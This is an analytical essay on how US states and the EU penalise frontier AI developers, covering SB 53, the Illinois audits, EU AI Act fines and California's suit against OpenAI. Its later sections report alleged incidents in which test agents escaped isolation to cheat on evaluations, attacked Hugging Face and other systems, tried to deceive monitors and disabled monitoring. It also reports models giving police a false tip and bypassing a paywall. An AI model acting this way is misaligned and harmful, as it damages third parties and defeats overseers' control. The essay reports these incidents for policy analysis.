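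The New York column is based on an account by IRMI, an insurance publisher, that stays close to the statutory wording. New York and Illinois both expressly rule out private lawsuits under their Acts. New York also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for any harm. This is odd in a law that does not require harm for a violation, but it could matter when a court decides how severe a violation was.

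The most important difference is the audit under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and must send the redacted copy to the attorney general.

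California's attorney general would probably learn of the skipped biological test only through a tip from an employee or a discrepancy in the company's publications. In Illinois, the developer would have to hire an outside auditor to look for evidence that it had followed its framework, and failing to hire one would also be a violation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement.

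Illinois has one penalty that does not go through the attorney general. From 2027, large developers must give the state's emergency management agency a statement that identifies their owners and contacts. The agency itself can charge $1,000 a day for a missing filing, after notice and a hearing.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state model. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the model as the basis for a national standard and calls this approach "reverse federalism". The model appeals to developers because they can write one framework and one set of reports for three states.

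### Texas and Colorado

Texas focuses on what a company meant to do. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. The attorney general must prove that intent but doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. Unequal results for different groups don't alone prove an intent to discriminate. A company gets 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue.

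Managers who skip a biological weapons test to meet a launch date are reckless, but they don't intend to help anyone build a weapon. They would probably not break the Texas law, even if someone later used the model in an attack.

Colorado's approach concerns decisions about individuals and has little to do with catastrophic risk. A 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent high-risk AI systems from discriminating in areas such as hiring and lending. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to take effect in January 2027. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people that an automated system is involved, explain unfavourable decisions and give people a way to challenge them. A company can break these duties even if its decision about the person was correct.

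### The Midas Project's complaint

The first public dispute over SB 53 arose about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

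The disagreement is over what triggers those safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the framework as requiring special protections for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project interpreted the framework as requiring these protections once a model was rated "high".

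OpenAI replied that this reading was wrong, though it admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in OpenAI's tests, and that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

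OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and relied on indirect tests while it developed better ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, who had explained the SB 1047 amendments two years earlier and was now general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that he did not find the documents ambiguous.

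If the state sued, what it had to prove would depend on which reading applied. On the Midas Project's reading, it would have to prove only that the model was rated "high", which OpenAI announced itself, and that the safeguards were missing. On OpenAI's reading, it would also have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, and each side would bring experts to argue about which tests to trust. Even when the state doesn't have to prove harm, a case can still involve technical disputes if the company's promise depends on a technical judgment.

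The state could bring a second charge over OpenAI's claim that it had complied. Honest confusion over an ambiguous document would be a good defence to that charge, but not to the charge of breaking the framework.

SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state here. But they also hesitate to impose penalties under unclear rules, which would favour OpenAI. The Act requires that it be interpreted liberally to achieve its purposes, and the state could argue that this also applies to frameworks written under it.

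OpenAI presented its statement as a clarification of what the framework had always meant. If the statement changed the framework, publishing it only in a model's safety report might not satisfy the duty to publish and justify changes.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Nobody in this dispute had to claim that GPT-5.3-Codex had hurt anyone. Under SB 1047, by contrast, the state would have had to show harm or an imminent threat before it could seek a penalty from OpenAI.

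### Do self-written rules reward weak promises?

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, found the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, describe it honestly and not violate it.

Suppose one developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for biological weapons risks before release, and that it will delay any model that fails. A rival promises to "conduct appropriate assessments, taking account of relevant risks". Each releases a model after one engineer has spent an afternoon trying a few questions. The first developer has clearly broken its framework, while the second can argue that an afternoon of testing was appropriate. The more careful promise creates more legal risk, even though both companies did the same thing.

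SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that addresses ten subjects, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from its own use of its models. A developer that leaves one out violates the Act even if it follows the framework it published. But the Act requires only that the developer describe how it "approaches" each subject. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection confirmed that the bill prescribed no particular standards and required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer might be able to satisfy the requirement on outside evaluators by explaining that it rarely uses them.

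The stronger limit is publicity, because a developer that weakens its framework has to do so in public, where journalists, investors and its own staff can criticise it. Publicity helps most when the developer drops a specific promise. If the promise was vague from the start, critics can only compare it with other companies' frameworks.

SB 1047 dealt with vagueness more directly by requiring a protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The rival's promise of "appropriate assessments" would probably have failed that test, but it may satisfy SB 53, which has no equivalent requirement. An Illinois audit would not solve the problem either, because an auditor can confirm that a company has followed a weak rule.

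There is a reasonable case for letting companies decide what their safety policies contain. Anthropic's 2024 letter described these policies as "wet clay" and warned that detailed rules could lock the industry into poor practices. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. These concerns support letting a company choose its tests, but they don't justify letting it describe a test so loosely that nobody can tell whether it took place.

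SB 53 therefore gives developers some incentive to make vague promises. The strength of that incentive depends partly on whether a $1 million penalty matters to companies this large. California had already drafted a rule that would remove much of it. That rule left developers to choose their own precautions but required them to state those precautions in checkable terms.

### Can a state make developers disclose?

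SB 53 also depends on the state's power to make companies publish information, which a developer has already challenged as exercised in another California law, AB 2013. That law requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post documentation about their training data. It has applied since January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. A developer that fails to post the documentation breaks the law, even if the failure harms no one.

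Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, at the end of December 2025. It argued that the law would take its property without compensation by forcing it to give away trade secrets, and would violate its right to free speech by compelling it to describe its data. It also argued that the law was too vague.

In March 2026, the federal judge in *xAI v. Bonta* refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. The judge found that xAI had described its alleged trade secrets too generally to show that it was likely to win on that point. The free speech claim also failed to persuade the judge, because the law requires factual information about a commercial product. The ruling was preliminary, so xAI could still try to prove its case with better evidence.

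SB 53 is less open to a trade secrets challenge than AB 2013, because it lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe and justify the redactions. It may be more open to a free speech challenge, because a framework explaining how a company thinks about catastrophe is closer to opinion than a factual list of data sources is. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism, because it thought the reports would force companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that a report on catastrophic AI risk does the same. California would answer that SB 53 requires companies to report what they do about the safety of their own products, and lets them choose the content. California's argument seems stronger,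 particularly for test results, but the court in the xAI case did not decide the point.

### Washington's promises and proposals

At the federal level, developers have so far mostly made commitments instead of facing penalties. On 29 September 2026 several signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

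A company owes no penalty just for breaking a voluntary commitment, but the FTC or the SEC could pursue it for falsely claiming to have kept the commitment.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going considerably further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. The law he called for would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. It would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

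State frontier laws mainly punish a developer after it has broken a rule. The newly proposed power to block training would stop the act itself, like refusing a nuclear plant permission to operate. The proposal departs sharply from Anthropic's 2024 letter, which warned against giving the state broad powers before harm occurred. Anthropic gave that warning partly because best practices were still unknown, so the new proposal needs officials who can judge which training runs are dangerous. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the proposal as "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to control.

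Federal law could also override the state rules, which is known as pre-emption. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposing state regulation of frontier AI. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Pre-emption must rest on the Constitution, an act of Congress or a federal rule that Congress has authorised.

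SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its Act only if the substitute also required independent audits. In August 2026, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) described it as unclear whether such provisions would protect the state laws from a federal challenge. Relying on pre-emption is therefore risky for a developer, because until a court or Congress intervenes, it is still liable to a penalty in California if it breaks its own framework.

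## What does the EU AI Act punish?

A developer that breaks its own framework may owe California $1 million. If it also offers its models in Europe, it could face a much larger fine under the EU AI Act, regardless of what it had promised. The Act became law in 2024 and covers companies anywhere that sell AI in the EU.

Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the Act "product safety legislation at heart". Under product safety law, a toy maker must test its toys and keep records before selling them. The Act applies the same approach to software, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses.

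### Bans, high-risk systems and general-purpose models

The Act bans a few practices outright. A company may not, for example, scrape faces indiscriminately from the internet to build a recognition database.

Companies can sell high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, only if they meet a long list of duties. They must manage the system's risks, check its training data, keep technical documents, and design it so that people can oversee it. A company that sells a hiring tool without these documents breaks the rules even if the tool treats every applicant fairly.

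The high-risk rules do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that already have their own safety rules.

The duties that matter most to frontier developers concern general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Every provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 computing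 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Article 55 requires these evaluations to reflect the state of the art and to include attempts to make the model misbehave. The developer that skipped its biological weapons test would therefore risk breaching the Act even if its framework had never mentioned the test. Deleting the promise before release might avoid a violation in California, but it would not remove the duty in Europe.

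The bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. This is a likely-harm standard, like the FTC's test for unfairness.

### How large are the fines?

Article 99 sets the maximum fines for most breaches, and DATUREX's *Art. 99 AI Act* summarises them. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives a separate maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models.

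| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practice (Article 99) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems (Article 99) | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information given to authorities (Article 99) | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breach by the provider of a general-purpose model (Article 101) | €15 million or 3% |

The higher figure applies, except that Article 99 gives small and medium-sized companies the lower one. A frontier developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million for failing to evaluate a model properly. California would have to prove hundreds of violations of SB 53 to reach a similar sum.

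Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider if it shows that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, failed to answer a request for information or answered it misleadingly, ignored a corrective measure, or refused access to a model. None of these grounds requires harm. Most concern the provider's behaviour during an investigation, so a company could owe a large fine for a misleading answer about a safe model.

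### Where harm still counts

Harm can make a fine larger. Under Article 99, authorities must consider how many people a breach affected, how much damage they suffered and what the company did to limit it. Article 101 mentions the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice, but not damage. The Commission would surely still treat a breach that led to deaths as a grave one.

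Harm also triggers reporting. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. This definition is broader than California's because a hiring tool that illegally rejected women could meet it without physically injuring anyone. Providers of high-risk systems will generally have 15 days to report, or two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. Providers of models with systemic risk already have to report "without undue delay".

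The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act, goes further by requiring signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days. A signatory would have to report stolen weights even if no one had misused them, while SB 53's theft category applies only if the theft results in death or injury.

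The most unusual provision, *Article 82*, covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still endanger health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. If a national authority finds such a danger, it must order the company to remove it. The company has to correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU, and the European Commission reviews whether the order was justified.

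Suppose a hospital uses AI software to decide which emergency patients to see first. The software passes every required test, but busy staff stop questioning its advice, and inspectors find that patients with unusual symptoms are waiting too long. The maker has broken no rule and owes no fine for selling the software, but the Act still lets the authority require a design change, a power that SB 53 does not include.

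Article 82 also requires only a risk, not an injury. But it covers just high-risk systems, so it will matter little before December 2027. Article 93 similarly lets the Commission ask a provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU.

### From questions to fines

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until a year later. The Office prefers to hold technical discussions with providers before using its formal powers, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these discussions the "first tool of choice".

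If these discussions aren't enough, the Commission can send a formal request for documents or information. Article 91 of the AI Act requires the request to state its legal basis, its purpose, what the Commission wants and the deadline. From this stage on, a misleading answer can lead to a fine.

The Commission can then evaluate the model itself if the documents leave doubts about compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts to do the work. CMS, a law firm, noted that draft procedural rules would let the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it. Evaluators with this access could run the skipped biological test themselves, so the Commission would not have to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous the model was. The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to Future of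 Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026).

After an evaluation, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider may offer its own commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The Commission does not otherwise have to follow a set order of steps. It also does not need a court's permission to impose a penalty, whereas an American agency in the SEC's position after *Jarkesy* would have to persuade a jury first. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

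National authorities are largely responsible for enforcing the rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, and many governments have been slow to prepare. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission their single point of contact. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the companies.

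Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission asked how companies stop people, or other AI systems, from stealing their models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission also asked what access companies give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release.

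These questions are about process, and a company can answer them all without having harmed anyone. The answers may reveal little if nobody checks them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, and to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

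### How has the Commission handled the laboratory incidents?

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. California is suing OpenAI over one of these incidents, the Hugging Face attack.

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of that attack from a company blog post. But Commission officials said both companies had briefed them before going public, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

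In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes Ruby code. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required. This could become a simple process violation, since the Commission would have to show only that the incident was reportable and that no report arrived. OpenAI could still dispute whether it was reportable, because the Act defines a serious incident as one involving serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights, and entering someone else's system may cause neither. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is broader.

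By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, explains that the companies had volunteered documents but the Office judged them insufficient. Uuk's newsletter reported in November that the Commission had asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

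On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

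The Commission's biggest legal difficulty is that the incidents happened during tests. Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, but excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

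The exclusion does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A model that was supposed to stay inside a laboratory but broke into a company's servers does not fit this definition well.

The Commission made a better argument when it told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies across a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The text of the Act partly supports this view. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, and a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which may be before training ends. These provisions would make little sense if developers had no duties until release.

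This reading is strongest for a model that the company later sells in Europe, because by then the company is plainly a provider and its earlier risk assessment is open to review. It is much weaker for a model the company never releases. If the Commission cannot act in that case, a developer could avoid these duties by letting only its own staff use its most dangerous model.

OpenAI and Anthropic could also object that a fine for the summer incidents would be retroactive. They disclosed the incidents in July, when the Act's duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching them. The Commission would have a stronger case over safety failures that continued after its power to fine began on 2 August, or over any misleading answers to its requests.

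Even if the Commission wins these arguments, its strongest remedy, removing a model from the market, may not help much. It has no effect on a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and is using another. Pandit would prefer measures that prevent the next incident, such as restricting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the safety problem. He also suggested checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code of Practice.

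If a signatory broke a commitment under the Code, that would be useful evidence that it had failed to meet its duties under the Act. Breaking the commitment is not itself a violation, unlike breaking a framework under SB 53.

### The comparison with data protection law

EU law already allows large fines without proof of harm. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for mishandling personal data. People whose data was mishandled can sue the company for compensation, but they must also prove that the violation harmed them.

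The Court of Justice explained the difference in *Österreichische Post* (2023). Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies from information such as where they lived. It linked one man to a party he disliked but did not share this with anyone. He said he felt exposed and insulted, and sought €1,000.

The Court held that a person claiming compensation under the GDPR must prove damage and a causal link to a breach, not just the breach itself. Emotional damage does not have to reach any level of seriousness to qualify. The Court contrasted compensation with the GDPR's fines, which are meant to punish and do not depend on whether any individual suffered damage.

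The second part of the ruling makes European law more generous to claimants than *TransUnion*, which barred people from seeking damages in federal court if their false alerts had never left the credit bureau's files. The Austrian claimant's label had never left the company's files either, but he could recover damages if he proved that the label had caused him real distress.

The AI Act adopts only the penalties from this system. It lets people complain to an authority but gives them no right to compensation, so someone injured by an AI system would have to seek it under the GDPR, the Product Liability Directive or national law.

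The GDPR cases also help explain what "intentionally or negligently" might mean for an AI developer. Deutsche Wohnen, a large German landlord, kept tenants' personal data in an archive that had no way to delete records the company no longer needed. Berlin's data protection authority fined it more than €14 million. A Berlin court threw out the fine because the authority had not tied the breach to an identified individual in the company's management.

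In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that an authority can fine a company without identifying the individual responsible or showing that managers knew about the breach. But it ruled out strict liability, so the authority must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Conduct counts as intentional or negligent if the company could not have been unaware that it broke the rules, whether or not the company actually realised this.

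The Court would probably read the same words in Article 101 of the AI Act the same way. If an engineer forgot to run a required biological weapons test, the Commission would not have to identify the engineer, and the executives could not escape a fine by saying that nobody had told them. The developer's best defence would be that the lapse happened despite a careful system for checking that tests took place.

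## What does California's lawsuit against OpenAI test?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, while the European Commission was still questioning the company about the same summer's incidents. The case, *People v. OpenAI*, concerns experiments inside the company's own laboratory. It has victims, but most of the state's complaint is about how OpenAI ran its tests. By the state's account, the company would have been just as careless if every AI agent had stayed inside the laboratory.

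### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its most advanced models could carry out cyberattacks. The tests were supposed to run in an environment cut off from the internet, but agents running on the models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's Attorney General alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together. According to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), OpenAI said the models were looking for information to help them cheat on the test and found it.

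Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own system was responsible.

### From a letter to a lawsuit

The first joint response was a letter from other states, and California did not sign it. In the letter, dated 3 August and addressed to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts wrote that the company "may have violated" consumer protection and data privacy laws. They also wrote that its failure to control its products posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm" to their states.

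The 15 officials told OpenAI to preserve its records, including any on earlier intrusions and on staff concerns about safeguards. They also asked it to stop prompting models to attempt advanced attacks until it had shown it could do so safely. Their letter cannot force OpenAI to stop, but OpenAI risks court sanctions if it destroys documents after receiving it.

By the end of September, California had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

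Attorney General Rob Bonta then sued. Six days later, he wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### What does the state allege?

Some allegations concern harm to outsiders. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the state alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked or entered databases of computer code, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health records. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

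That number is not a count of outsiders harmed, because an agent can escape its limits without damaging anyone's computer, and one alleged attack was on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Bonta described the incidents as involving "access to third-party networks and websites", but he complained that OpenAI had not supplied the details needed to evaluate them. *California sued OpenAI* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) includes a summary of the complaint written by ChatGPT, which is weaker evidence than the complaint itself. According to that summary, OpenAI had made only 27 incidents public, and Hugging Face's whole security team spent two weeks repairing the damage.

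The state also alleges that OpenAI endangered the public. According to the state, the company knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, and deliberately ran experiments without safeguards that it uses in its public products. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's own report in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes his view of the law: "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place."

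The state also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it closely monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He listed steps OpenAI had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

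The first part of that reply has some support. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four nonprofits against five developers, cites press reports that Anthropic's models gave Philadelphia police a false tip and got past a paywall to reach vote data in Georgia. If the whole industry has trouble containing its agents, OpenAI can argue that its precautions were normal. But this does not answer the charge about promises, because a company that says its tests are secure when they are not has misled people, even if its rivals have the same problem.

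### Unfair competition

The state's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general sue over unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices without proving that anyone was injured.

The allegations about promises fit the word "fraudulent" best. The state would have to show that OpenAI's statements about its testing were likely to deceive the public. It could do so by comparing them with the company's internal records, which is one reason the dispute over subpoenas matters. OpenAI could argue that a phrase like "robust monitoring" is too vague to be false, or that people do not consider how a laboratory isolates its experiments when they choose a chatbot.

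The allegations about danger fit better under "unfair", where the law is less settled. Some California courts weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, while others borrow the FTC's test. Under either approach, a judge would ask how much harm the practice had done or was likely to do.

Private organisations must also have lost money or property to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a requirement that does not apply to Bonta. The California Supreme Court made this requirement easier to meet in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where it held that staff time spent countering a practice that threatens an organisation's mission can count as a loss. A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the attack on 29 September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The four nonprofits sued in November and could try the argument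 accepted in *Aetna*.

### Is SB 53 part of the case?

California brings two claims against OpenAI, unfair competition and public nuisance, and the complaint's title cites only the laws behind them. The state has not brought a separate claim under SB 53, though that law would seem the most natural fit for a case about a frontier developer's safety practices.

SB 53 could still matter within the unfair competition claim, because the state can base an "unlawful" practice on another law without naming that law in the title. For example, if OpenAI broke its published safety framework, the state could treat the breach as an unlawful business practice. Neither Boone's report nor the CNBC account mentions SB 53, which suggests that any role it has is minor.

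One possible reason for this, inferred rather than stated, is that SB 53's reporting duty fits the incident badly. Its loss-of-control category requires death or bodily injury, and the damage at Hugging Face was to computer systems. The category for models that deceive their developer fits better, since the state alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive the company's monitors. But the state would also have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

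The duty to follow a published framework looks more promising, but the state accuses OpenAI of breaking its "internal policies", which are not necessarily part of the framework. Even if they are, OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project shows that it will contest what its framework requires.

The strongest reason to sue under the Unfair Competition Law is probably that it allows an order changing how a developer runs its tests. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty, but not an order of that kind.

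SB 53 allows much larger penalties than the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the maximum would be $80 million under SB 53 and $200,000 under the older law. California would have good reason to bring a strong SB 53 claim, so the omission of SB 53 from the lawsuit is modest evidence that Bonta's lawyers saw problems with such a claim. They may also be waiting for more documents, since plaintiffs can often add claims later.

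### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a condition that interferes with a whole community's health, comfort or use of property. Typical examples are a factory that fills a neighbourhood with smoke and a building that is a fire hazard. Section 3494 of California's Civil Code, which the state cites, allows authorised public officials to remove, or "abate", a public nuisance.

California's Civil Code requires a public nuisance to affect a community or a considerable number of people at the same time, though not necessarily equally. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about street gangs, the California Supreme Court added that the interference must be both substantial and unreasonable. A court decides whether it is unreasonable by weighing the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the conduct.

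The claim therefore requires some harm to the public, or at least a serious threat of it, but not a plaintiff seeking compensation. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, despite knowing it was dangerous. The companies were to pay for inspecting homes and removing the hazard before it poisoned more children. That reasoning helps Bonta because it treats preventing future injury as the purpose of the remedy. But the court had extensive medical evidence about what lead does to children, and nobody has comparable evidence about escaped AI agents.

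Fear of future harm may not be enough to support the state's claim. In *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), property owners near an airport sued over fuel tanks they feared might explode. A California appeals court held that they could not base a private nuisance claim solely on fear of a future injury. The ruling doesn't block this case, because the attorney general is not a neighbouring landowner, but OpenAI could make a similar argument.

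OpenAI could also dispute whether there is an affected community, since the alleged victims are scattered across several countries and have little in common except an internet connection. The state answers that this connection is what matters, alleging that almost any service relying on a computer or the internet could be at risk. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of endangering state systems.

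Courts have been reluctant to extend nuisance law to everything dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because the company did not control the drugs after selling them. Florida's nuisance claim against OpenAI is open to a similar objection. EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes that claim as covering how OpenAI markets, sells and distributes ChatGPT. California's claim is closer to a traditional nuisance claim, because OpenAI was running the agents itself when their effects spread beyond its premises.

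The hardest question may be what counts as unreasonable. A developer that never tests whether its model can hack will not know how dangerous the model is, and SB 53 itself requires large developers to explain how they assess dangerous capabilities. Bonta's case is therefore much stronger against poor containment than against the tests themselves, and a court would be making a mistake if it discouraged testing along with poor containment.

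### What does the state want?

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct he calls risky.

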